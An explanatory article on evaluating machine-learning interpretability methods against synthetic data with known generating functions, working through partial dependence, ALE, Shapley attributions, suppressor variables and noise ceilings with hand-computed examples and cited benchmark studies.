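# Testing interpretability methods on synthetic data with known functions: recovery scores, random seeds and the limits of correlation

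## What a test against a known function is

An explanation method, or interpretability method, is a procedure for describing how a trained machine-learning model turns its inputs into predictions. It may produce a ranking of the inputs by importance, a breakdown of one prediction into numerical contributions, or a curve of the prediction against a single input. People use these methods on models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees.

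A test against a known function checks an explanation method on synthetic data. The researcher writes down a formula, called the generating function, produces a dataset from it, and trains a model on that dataset. The researcher then applies the method to the model and compares the resulting explanation with the formula, which is not possible with ordinary data.

### Why real data cannot settle the matter

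Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict blood pressure, and an explanation method draws a curve that rises with age up to sixty and then levels off. To check the curve, the hospital would need to know the true relation between age and blood pressure, all else equal, and if it knew that, it would have little need for the curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, note that in practice nobody knows the true function or the true distribution of the inputs, so both must be estimated. Checking an explanation only against what the model does is not much easier. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a classification, calls the correct explanation on real datasets "fundamentally ill-defined", because a network may rely on shortcuts far from human intuition.

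People often fall back on judging an explanation by whether it looks reasonable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed how much the two can differ. They replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps that mark the pixels behind a prediction. With two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, the maps did not change, however many layers were randomized. With two others, the outline of the bird in the picture stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. A map that stays the same without the learned weights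 cannot be describing what the model learned, but nobody would discover this just by looking at the map.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures across the field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using a standard analysis.

Good predictions do not show that a model's explanation is correct. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated an outcome as 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) plus noise, where X₅ was almost exactly the square of another input, X₃. A model trained on X₁, X₅ and X₆ had a typical test error of 0.528, and one trained on X₃ instead of X₅ had 0.539. This difference was about as large as the spread between repeated runs. On real data, either model's curves could have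 been accepted as a finding. Here the formula is known, so we can tell that X₅ enters it directly and X₃ does not.

Researchers have tried to do without such an answer key by measuring fidelity, which is how well an explanation reproduces the model's own output. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) object in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that explanations with similar fidelity can still contradict each other. They also cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics of all kinds.

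### The test in four steps

Take the generating function

y = 2x₁ + x₂² + noise

and add a third input, x₃, that plays no part in it. Writing this down is the first step. The formula has a straight line, a bend and a decoy, so a method can go wrong on it in several ways: it may flatten the bend, get the slope of the line wrong, or find an effect of x₃ where none exists. Decoys are common in published tests. scikit-learn's *make_friedman1*, a ready-made test function in a widely used Python library, generates ten inputs by default and uses only five of them.

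Next the researcher draws each input independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, computes the formula's output, and adds noise drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. If x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = −0.6 and x₃ = 0.9, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.56. With noise of +0.05, the recorded outcome is 0.61. Repeating this a thousand times produces a dataset of a thousand rows. The computer's random-number generator starts from a number called the random seed. Reusing the seed reproduces the same rows, while changing it gives different rows from the same formula. Seeds can also fix a model's initial weights and the order of its training examples.

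The third step is to train a model on the rows and apply the explanation method to it. The training program receives the inputs and recorded outcomes but not the formula, and the fitted model may differ from that formula.

Finally, the researcher scores the result against the known answer with a recovery score, a number that measures how closely the estimate matches the truth. The researcher usually has to work out the known answer from the formula, because each method estimates a particular quantity, called its target quantity (or "estimand" in statistics), rather than the formula itself. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) ran the explanation method directly on the true function, with 10,000 fresh data points, and compared the result with the same method's results on fitted models. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025)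 uses a similar approach on a smaller scale, with eight inputs, 500 samples and a formula containing many products such as 3x₁x₂x₃, to test whether the method can tell which inputs act jointly.

### Curves and attributions, worked by hand

For the arithmetic, suppose the fitted model has learned the formula perfectly, so that its prediction is 2x₁ + x₂².

This is an additive model, one whose prediction is a constant plus a separate function of each input:

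f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃)

In the example, f₁ is 2x₁, f₂ is x₂² and f₃ is zero everywhere. A response curve shows how the outcome, or a model's prediction, changes as one input changes, so the true response curves are a line of slope 2, a parabola and a flat line. Their heights are arbitrary because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, adding a constant to one component and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction the same. The pair 2x₁ + 5 and x₂² − 5, for instance, would fit the data equally well. Researchers therefore usually centre each curve so that its average is zero.

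To draw an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, one takes a single case, holds all inputs but one at their recorded values, and varies the remaining one. For the case above, with x₁ = 0.1, the ICE curve for x₂ is 0.2 + x₂². A case with x₁ = −0.1 gives −0.2 + x₂², the same parabola set 0.4 lower. Partial dependence is the average of the ICE curves over all n cases in the data:

PD(x₂) = (1/n) × the sum over cases i of f(x₁⁽ⁱ⁾, x₂, x₃⁽ⁱ⁾)

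With just these two cases it is x₂² exactly.

An average effect can hide effects that differ between cases. Goldstein and colleagues simulated an outcome that rose with X₂ at a slope of 5 when X₃ was zero or more and fell at the same slope when X₃ was negative. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, and they called the conclusion that X₂ does not matter "plainly wrong". The ICE curves showed both slopes. But the average slope in the formula is zero, so partial dependence gave a correct estimate of the average, and the error was to read that average as a statement about each case.

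Partial dependence has a second weakness when inputs are correlated. It pairs every value of one input with the recorded values of all the others, including combinations that never occur in the data, where a flexible model may predict almost anything. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid this by building the curve from small steps. The method divides the range of x₂ into intervals. For the cases in each interval, it computes how much the prediction changes from the lower edge to the upper edge and averages those changes. It then adds up the averages from left to right. With edges at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the changes are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The term 2x₁ cancels because it is the same at both edges of an interval.

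| Value of x₂ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE, case with x₁ = 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.20 |
| ICE, case with x₁ = −0.1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Partial dependence (mean of the two) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| ALE, running total | 0.00 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.75 | 0.00 |
| ALE, centred | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.33 | −0.08 | 0.67 |

After centring, partial dependence and ALE agree here because the inputs are independent and the model is exact. Apley (2016) ran nearly the same test under harder conditions in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, the paper that introduced ALE. The function was Y = X₁ + X₂² plus noise, but X₁ and X₂ were so strongly correlated that each almost determined the other. Apley drew 200 points, fitted a small neural network, computed both curves, and repeated the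 procedure on 50 new datasets. The ALE curves came close to the true line and the true parabola every time, but on many of the datasets the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. An analyst with one real dataset would have had two conflicting curves and no known function to check them against.

Feature attribution assigns each input a number for its contribution to a single prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base these numbers on Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they are used to divide a payoff among players. An input's contribution is the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known. For a linear model with independent inputs, this is the input's weight times its distance from its mean. In the case above, the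 contribution of x₁ is 2 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.2.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that Shapley attributions recover the component functions of an additive model. For the curved term, x₂ therefore gets x₂² minus its average, 0.36 − 0.333 = 0.027, and x₃ gets zero. All the attributions plus the average prediction, 0.333, add up to 0.56, as they should.

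Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead define the importance of an input as the drop in the model's output when the researcher alters that input by a fixed rule. If the rule is to replace the input with its mean, x₂ gets 0.56 − 0.20 = 0.36, while x₁ still gets 0.2. The two definitions give different answers here about which input matters more, even though both calculations are correct and the model is perfect.

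### Rankings, numbers and curves

How hard a test is to pass and to score depends on what the method returns. A ranking of the inputs is the easiest output to check. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) calls importance global when it covers an input's whole range and local when it concerns a single case. One common global measure is the average distance of a response curve from its mean. This distance is 1 for 2x₁, about 0.26 for x₂² and 0 for x₃, so the correct ranking is x₁, x₂, x₃. Three inputs have six possible orders, so a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

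Attributions contain more information than a ranking because there are three numbers for each of a thousand cases. Each number has a true value once the researcher has chosen a definition of attribution. A method can get the ranking right and still get many of these numbers wrong.

A curve is harder still to score, because the researcher must first decide where along the curve to compare, whether to centre it, and how much the sparsely populated ends should count. Heiß and colleagues compared centred curves at 100 points, placed so that equal shares of the data fell between them, and dropped the outermost point at each end. The researcher must then combine the gaps into one number, even though curves can be wrong in different ways. Suppose a method reports a slanted line, 0.5x₂, in place of the parabola. The line's importance is 0.25, almost exactly that of the true curve, and the ranking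 is correct, but the shape is wrong. Its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between estimate and truth, is 0.172. A flat line does better, with an MSE of 0.089, even though it implies that x₂ has no effect.

### True to what, scored how, repeated over what

What a result from such a test means depends partly on what the explanation should be true to. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes explanations "true to the model", which suit someone asking why a model refused a loan, from those "true to the data", which suit someone studying what drives the response to a drug. Test builders often hope that the same explanation will be both. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package that plants a signal at a known place in a time series, relies on the argument that an accurate model is probably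 using the planted signal if that signal is the only useful information.

The result also depends on how the researcher scores the match. Pearson correlation measures how well one set of values fits a straight-line function of another, so an estimate of half the true size, 0.5x₂², gets a perfect score, but its mean squared error after centring is 0.022. Liu and colleagues correlate attributions with true Shapley values, while Heiß and colleagues report squared error.

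The meaning of a score such as "0.90 ± 0.02 over several seeds" depends on what the seeds controlled. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, each of four seeds produced a new dataset, model and set of attributions, so the spread includes random variation from every stage. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, reports a spread over three seeds that changed the initial weights but not the order of the training examples. The paper discloses this, describes the spread as a lower bound on the full variation, and gives the one line of code that would also have shuffled the order.

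## Which truth is being recovered

In a test on synthetic data, three things could count as the truth: the function that generated the data, the function the fitted model learned, and the exact value, for a given function, of the quantity the method estimates, such as a partial dependence curve. The same explanation can score very differently against each.

### A correct explanation of a wrong model

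The formula from the previous section is y = 2x₁ + x₂² + noise, with independent inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. Suppose a researcher trains a linear regression, which can only fit straight lines, on data from this formula. Because x₂ and −x₂ have the same square, the best straight line through the parabola is flat, at the parabola's average height of 1/3. Given enough data, the fitted model will be very close to 2x₁ + 1/3.

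The partial dependence curve of this model for x₂ is correctly a flat line, because the prediction does not change with x₂. The curve's mean squared error is zero against the fitted model and 0.089 against the centred parabola in the formula, as calculated earlier. All of that 0.089 comes from the choice of a linear model, not from partial dependence. A broken method that drew a parabola for every input would score better against the formula on x₂, even though it would misdescribe the model.

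*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) gave this difficulty its name. When an explanation scores badly, the fault may lie with the method or with the model, and the score does not distinguish between them. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) describes the same confusion in tests on images. People expect a network that recognises baseball bats to use the bat, so they mark down an explanation that highlights the hitter and the glove. But the network may be using the hitter and the glove, even if its accuracy is high.

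Kim and colleagues therefore trained networks on plain images of letters and boxes. Before scoring any explanation, they used new images of every combination to check that the network's answer depended only on the intended objects. Ten methods did reasonably well on average when the answer depended on one object. When it depended on several objects, no method's highlighted region overlapped the correct region by more than half on average. Because Kim and colleagues had verified what the networks were doing, this result does count against the methods.

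### Separating the model's errors from the method's

Another remedy is to skip the training and apply the method directly to the generating function, so that any remaining error must come from the method. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, did this for interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another, and then repeated the test with fitted models. The eight scenarios each had eight inputs between 0 and 1. One function was purely additive, another was x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, and a third scenario used the same formula with two correlated inputs. For each of five random seeds, Oh trained a random forest, XGBoost (another ensemble of decision trees) and a small neural network on 3,000 noisy rows.

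The formula gives the right answer for each case. For a term c·xᵢxⱼ, the interaction is c times the distance of xᵢ from its mean times the distance of xⱼ from its mean. With 5x₃x₄ and means of 0.5, a case with x₃ = 0.9 and x₄ = 0.8 has an interaction of 5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. For each method, Oh also checked whether the highest scores went to the pairs of inputs that really interact. The table shows the share of true pairs among the top-scoring ones, averaged over the seven scenarios that contain interactions. The comparison method, k-SII, extends Shapley values to pairs of inputs.

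| Method | True function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh's method | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 0.856 |
| k-SII | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.948 |

Both methods score nearly perfectly on the formulas, so this test found no basic flaw in either. The lower scores on fitted models are harder to interpret because, as Oh points out, they combine the method's error with the model's. In the additive scenario, however, the error can be traced to the model. Oh's measure is exactly zero for any pair of inputs that do not interact in a function. It was zero on the formula but reached 0.069 of a standard deviation of the output on the random forest. The forest had learned interactions that were absent from the data-generating process, and the method correctly detected them.

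Friedman's H-statistic, an older measure that gives one score per pair for the whole dataset, shows the opposite case. It ranked the true pairs first on every formula and every random forest, but its score fell to 0.543 on XGBoost and 0.152 on the neural networks. When Oh averaged the other methods' scores over cases, they still ranked the true pairs first on those same models. The networks had therefore learned the interactions, and the H-statistic failed to pick them out. (Heiß and colleagues go further for partial dependence and ALE, and split the error of a curve into several sources.)

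Some interpretability methods designed for neural networks need access to the network's internal layers, so they cannot be tested on a formula alone. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) therefore set the networks' weights by hand, without training, so that each network computes its dataset's outcomes exactly. Each pair of dataset and network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function. For comparison, they also trained networks on the same data, with five random initialisations.

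On a plain weighted sum of inputs, six of the seven methods had an error of 0.000 on the hand-built networks, and errors on the trained ones were at most 0.006. Another dataset included inputs that add the same amount to every class's score and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities. On this dataset, DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through a network, had an average error of 62.9 on the hand-built networks and 0.002 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues traced the larger error to a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong output. They would have missed this mistake if they had tested only trained networks. With the step in the right place, the error was zero.

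Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a method's performance on hand-built networks may not carry over to trained networks. When some inputs cancelled the effect of others, for example, three gradient-based methods had errors of 0.175 on the hand-built networks and between 0.060 and 0.108 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that their construction forces gradients to zero more often than training does.

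An older design keeps the trained model and measures each gap separately. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained an additive "student" model to imitate the predictions of a neural network "teacher", and used the student's curves as the explanation. The true formula was a sum of functions of eight inputs, with terms such as x₂³ and x₆ log|x₆|, and they added two decoy inputs. A teacher with two layers of 512 units had a typical error of 0.14 on new data, and one with a single layer of eight units had an error of 0.48.

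The students imitated the larger teacher to within about 0.08 and the smaller one to within 0.14. The larger teacher's curves matched the formula except at sharp bends, while the smaller teacher's had only its rough shape. The smaller teacher was much further from the formula than from its student, so most of that mismatch came from the teacher. As another check, Tan and colleagues picked points where a teacher's curves departed from the formula and predicted that the teacher would make large errors there, and it did. If the curves had misdescribed the teacher, there would have been no reason for the prediction to succeed.

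### One function, several correct curves

Even with a perfect model, the right answer depends on how an input's contribution is defined. Lee and colleagues derived their answers by resetting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero. Suppose a switch raises an input's weight from 1 to 3, the input equals 2 and the switch is on, so the output is 6. Resetting the input to zero lowers the output by 6. Its Shapley value, with zero and "off" as the baseline, is the average of 2 (the input's effect before the switch is on) and 6 (its effect afterwards), which is 4. In the *XAI-Units* test with switches of this kind, a Shapley method had an error of 0.073 on perfect networks. Some or all of that error may come from the difference in definitions.

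The same problem arises with curves. Suppose the function is x₁x₂, with no noise and no fitted model, and both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Among cases with a given x₁, the average x₂ is then 0.8x₁.

Partial dependence averages x₂ over all cases. That average is zero, so the curve is x₁ × 0, a flat line. ALE uses only the cases near each value of x₁, where x₂ averages 0.8x₁. A small step in x₁ changes the function by x₂ times the step, so the average change is 0.8x₁ times the step. Adding up the steps gives 0.4x₁². Since x₁² averages 1, centring turns this into 0.4(x₁² − 1).

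To turn Shapley values into a curve, Tan and colleagues averaged the attributions of all cases that share a value of the input. The result depends on how the method fills in an input it treats as unknown. The interventional version draws it from all recorded values, as partial dependence does. Before either input is known, the expected prediction is 0.8, the average of x₁x₂. Knowing only one input makes it zero, and knowing both makes it x₁x₂. Averaged over the two orders, the attribution of x₁ is

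½[(0 − 0.8) + (x₁x₂ − 0)] = ½(x₁x₂ − 0.8)

Among cases with the same x₁, this averages 0.4(x₁² − 1). ALE gives the same curve here, although the two would differ for a function such as x₁²x₂.

The conditional version fills in the unknown input with values that are plausible given the known one. Knowing x₁ alone now gives an expected prediction of 0.8x₁², and knowing x₂ alone gives 0.8x₂². The attribution becomes

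½[(0.8x₁² − 0.8) + (x₁x₂ − 0.8x₂²)]

Among cases with a given x₁, the average of x₂² is 0.64x₁² + 0.36, and the whole expression averages 0.544(x₁² − 1).

| Centred curve for x₁ | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ALE | −0.40 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| Average interventional Shapley value | −0.40 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| Average conditional Shapley value | −0.54 | 0.00 | 1.63 |

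Every row is exact, so a researcher who used the partial dependence curve as the answer key would mark a perfect ALE estimate as wrong. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives general formulas for two correlated normal inputs, which show how the right answer depends on how a method handles the missing input. If the inputs are independent, all four centred curves agree. Attributions for single cases can still differ from the curve, because Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved.

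Tan and colleagues encountered a mild version of this when they added interactions to their formula. The new term x₁x₂ left the curve for x₂ unchanged, because x₁ averaged zero. Another new term, |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|, changed the curve for x₄. Averaged over x₃, it equals 1/(2|x₄| + 1), which peaks at 1 when x₄ = 0 and falls to 1/3 when x₄ = ±1. The correct curve for x₄ includes that peak, even though no term in the formula has that shape.

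Researchers disagree about which version of Shapley values to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one camp that recommends the interventional version almost everywhere, because they think the conditional version confuses association with causation. The other camp objects that the interventional version evaluates a model on combinations of inputs that never occur. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no importance because the model does not use it, while conditional values gave it some because it is correlated with inputs the model does use.

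Chen and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer, using real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulating a drug response as the sum of 40 of them, plus noise. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one input from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. The interventional values described the lasso correctly, but the lasso had left out some of the 40. Switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated inputs, improved the interventional ranking without any change to the explanation method. A researcher who saw only the first comparison could easily have concluded that the interventional version was the worse method.

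### Inputs that only cancel noise

The conflict between describing the model and describing the data is sharpest for suppressor variables. These are inputs that have no association with the outcome but improve predictions by cancelling noise in another input. Suppose a blood marker x₁ is the sum of a disease signal s and a person's natural baseline d, and a second measurement x₂ records only the baseline:

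x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, y = s

Let s and d be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. On its own, x₂ does not help predict y, because d is independent of s. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. With both inputs, the model x₁ − x₂ gives s exactly, so the error is zero.

For a patient with s = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and the prediction is 1. The interventional Shapley values are 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. The conditional values are 1.25 and −0.25, so conditioning shrinks the attribution to x₂ but doesn't remove it.

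Rick Wilming, Stefan Haufe and colleagues regard such attributions as errors. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), they define an input as important if it statistically depends on the outcome, which excludes x₂. They are mainly concerned with how people read explanations. A doctor who sees a large attribution for x₂ may conclude that a person's baseline is related to the disease. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that explanation methods do not distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, a variable that influences both the outcome and another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns against using such explanations as advice, because changing a suppressor would change the prediction but could not change the actual outcome.

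Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested this view on neural networks in *XAI-TRIS*. They generated 64-by-64-pixel images containing T-shaped and L-shaped Tetris blocks and trained networks to tell two classes apart. They combined four kinds of problem with three kinds of background to make twelve datasets of 40,000 images each. The correct explanation was the set of pixels in the blocks. In one kind of background, neighbouring pixels were correlated, so a pixel next to a block carried information about the noise inside the block and could act as a suppressor.

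Most of the sixteen explanation methods did worse on correlated backgrounds than on plain random noise. In two of the four problems, a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, did better than nearly all of them on the correlated backgrounds. This suggests that a method can score well by finding the block, even if its output doesn't reflect how the network works. Clark and colleagues allow for networks that use only some of a block's pixels by choosing scores that penalize such omissions lightly. But their answer key comes from the data alone, so it does not record whether a network used the background.

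If the network used a feature, a faithful explanation has to include it. Akhavan Rahnama holds that explanations in general must be true to the model, and that a mismatch with the data-generating process is not enough to fault them. The small example supports this. If the instrument that measures x₂ fails and reads zero, the model x₁ − x₂ predicts s + d. Its mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, twice that of the simpler model that never used x₂. An engineer responsible for the model would want to know about that dependence, and an explanation that gave x₂ no importance would hide it.

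The example also shows that the formula alone cannot settle the dispute. A researcher could draw x₁ and x₂ directly from a joint normal distribution, with variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, and then define the outcome as y = x₁ − x₂. The data would have the same distribution as before, but x₂ would now appear in the generating function with a slope of −1. A test that scored curves against that function would penalise a method that treated x₂ as irrelevant. Wilming and Haufe's definition would still exclude x₂, because it remains unrelated to y.

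Both sides are right about their own goal. A method such as the one in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which aims to give suppressors no importance, suits a scientist looking for variables related to a disease, but it is the wrong tool for finding out what a model depends on. A benchmark score for either kind of method means little unless the benchmark states which goal it tests.

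### Why curves are centred before scoring

The heights of the curves in an additive model are arbitrary, so a difference in height between an estimated curve and the true one should not count as an error. *InstaSHAP* (2025) writes the model with a separate constant term, which holds the overall level once the curves are centred.

Without centring, a method that recovers a function's shape exactly can still get a poor score. Suppose x₁ in the formula 2x₁ + x₂² ran from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. The average of 2x₁ would be 1, so the partial dependence curve for x₂ would be x₂² + 1. Its mean squared error against x₂² would be 1. Subtracting each curve's average from it would reduce the error to zero.

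The researcher must centre both curves over the same points. x₂² averages 0.5 over the five values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, but 1/3 over the whole range. If the researcher subtracts one average from the estimate and the other from the true function, two identical parabolas end up 1/6 apart everywhere, with a mean squared error of 0.028.

With interactions in the model, more than a constant can move between terms. The function x₁x₂ is also equal to

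(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) + x₁ + x₂ − 1

In the first form, x₁ has no curve of its own, and in the second it has a line of slope 1. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) shows that reading such terms directly can lead to contradictory conclusions on real data. It proposes the functional ANOVA, which moves everything a single input can explain out of the interaction and into that input's curve. For independent inputs with mean zero, this gives the first form.

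Centring removes only a curve's vertical offset. In an additive model, the data also determine each curve's scale, because doubling one curve changes the predictions and no other curve can compensate. A score that ignores scale therefore misses errors in the size of a response curve. Tests on hidden variables are different, because a method may be able to recover those variables only up to scale.

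## Building the synthetic data, and how far the results carry to real data

The formula used so far, y = 2x₁ + x₂² + noise, is an easy test because its inputs are independent and evenly spread, each affects y separately, and the noise is small. Real data rarely have all of these features. Anyone who builds a benchmark must decide how to handle each one, and each decision can hide a weakness in the methods being tested.

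### What each choice can hide

Many attribution methods for neural networks use the gradient, which is the slope of the prediction with respect to an input at its current value. One of the simplest, Input*Gradient, multiplies that slope by the input. For the term 2x₁, this gives 2x₁, the exact contribution measured from zero. For x₂², the slope is 2x₂, so the method gives 2x₂², twice the true contribution. A benchmark with only linear terms would not reveal this error.

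The coverage of the inputs matters most at the ends of a curve. Among 1,000 values drawn evenly from −3 to 3, about 167 are above 2. Among 1,000 drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about 23 are above 2 and only one or two are above 3. If the true function bends at 3, the second dataset has almost no information about the bend, and a benchmark with evenly spread inputs hides this difficulty. (One 2026 time-series study, discussed later, adds random jumps to its inputs to widen their coverage.)

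If inputs are strongly dependent, a model can predict well from the wrong ones, as Zhang and colleagues found. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. A model that has learned 2x₁ ignores x₂, but its error, x₁ − x₂, has a variance of only 0.02. The outcome's variance is 3.98, so the model's R², the share of that variance it explains, is 0.995.

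A benchmark needs functions with interactions to distinguish methods that divide a joint effect differently. Occlusion sets one input to zero and records how much the output drops. Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs together from zero to their actual values, averages the output's slope with respect to each input along the way, and multiplies each average by that input's value. Both methods give the same scores on an additive function. But for the function x₁x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, where the output is 2, Occlusion gives each input a score of 2 and Integrated Gradients gives each a score of 1.

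Irrelevant inputs, or decoys, are harder to rule out in a small sample. With 200 rows, the correlation between the outcome and a decoy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the largest correlation among 100 decoys will usually be close to 0.2. With a million rows, the largest would be about 0.003. A very large sample also lets the model learn the formula closely, so the researcher can attribute remaining errors to the explanation method with more confidence. However, few real studies have that much data.

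### The noise ceiling

Noise limits how well any model can predict, however good it is. The best score that the noise permits is called the noise ceiling. For R², Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, gives it as

ceiling = 1 − (variance of the noise) / (variance of the observed outcome)

In the running example, 2x₁ has a variance of 1.333 and x₂² has a variance of 0.089. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01, so the ceiling on R² is 1 − 0.01/1.432 = 0.993. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the ceiling would be 1 − 1/2.422 = 0.587. An R² of 0.58 would then be close to the best possible, although it would be poor in the low-noise version.

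A model can come close to the ceiling and still have a badly wrong curve. The linear regression from the previous section, 2x₁ + 1/3, misses the parabola. Its R² is 0.931 with low noise and 0.550 with high noise. Both are 94% of the ceiling because x₂² accounts for so little of the outcome's variance.

The ceiling applies to predictions of noisy outcomes but not to a response curve scored against the formula itself, because noise averages out as data accumulate. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 outcomes recorded at the same input values typically differs from the true value by 0.1, and the average of 10,000 differs by 0.01. High noise therefore makes the curve hard to recover only if the sample is too small to average it out.

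### One million synthetic ocean maps

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a benchmark around a typical climate problem, predicting a region's climate from a map of sea-surface temperatures. Each map has 458 points on a 10-by-10-degree grid, and each value is an anomaly, the departure from the normal temperature for the season. They drew one million maps from a normal distribution with the correlations between points found in real monthly observations, so neighbouring parts of the ocean tend to warm and cool together.

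The outcome is the sum of 458 functions, one for each point. Each function is piecewise linear, with six straight segments joined at five break points. One break is always at zero, where the function's value is also zero, so a map of normal temperatures produces a normal outcome. Mamalakis and colleagues placed the other breaks at random percentiles of the input. They drew the slopes at random too, but with the observed correlations, so that neighbouring points have similar functions.

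With an additive function and a baseline of zero, the true contribution of a point is the value of its function. Suppose one point's function has a slope of 1 between 0 and 1 and a slope of 3 beyond that. At an anomaly of 2, its contribution is 1 + 3 = 4. The gradient there is 3, so Input*Gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6. Integrated Gradients uses the average slope of 2 and gives 2 × 2 = 4, as does Occlusion.

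They trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 maps and kept the other 100,000 for testing. Its R² on the test maps was slightly above 99%, compared with 65% for a linear regression. They wanted a nearly perfect network because they thought it was fair to judge the explanations against the formula only if the network had learned it. For each test map, they then correlated a method's attributions with the true contributions across the 458 points.

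| Method | What it computes for each point | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope at the current value | Near 0 |
| Smooth Gradient | Slope averaged over copies of the map with added noise | Near 0 |
| Input*Gradient | Slope times the input | About 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | Average slope from zero, times the input | About 0.8 |
| Occlusion-1 | Change in output when the input is set to zero | About 0.8 |
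| LRP-z | Share of the prediction, passed back layer by layer | About 0.8 |

The gradient methods estimate sensitivity, which is how much the prediction would change if the input changed, so their near-zero scores do not show that they are inaccurate. At a point with a slope of 2 and an anomaly of −0.5, the sensitivity is +2 but the contribution is −1. Two of the four successful methods, Input*Gradient and LRP-z, are equivalent in a network of this type, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

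Another version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses only the positive signals inside the network when it passes the prediction back, so every attribution has the same sign as the prediction. On one map with a positive prediction, it marked the whole Atlantic as a positive contributor, although its true contribution was negative. Deep Taylor decomposition, a closely related method, had the same problem and returned nothing when the prediction was negative.

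The best methods scored 0.8, whereas Occlusion and Integrated Gradients would give every contribution exactly, with a correlation of 1, if applied directly to the formula. The gap must therefore come from differences between the network and the formula. A likely cause is the correlation between neighbouring points, which lets a network shift some of the weight from one point to the next with almost no loss of accuracy, as in the example of x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁. So an R² above 99% did not guarantee accurate attributions. When Mamalakis and colleagues applied Input*Gradient to the linear regression, a poorer model, the average correlation fell to about 0.55.

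### Testing across functions, scores and kinds of data

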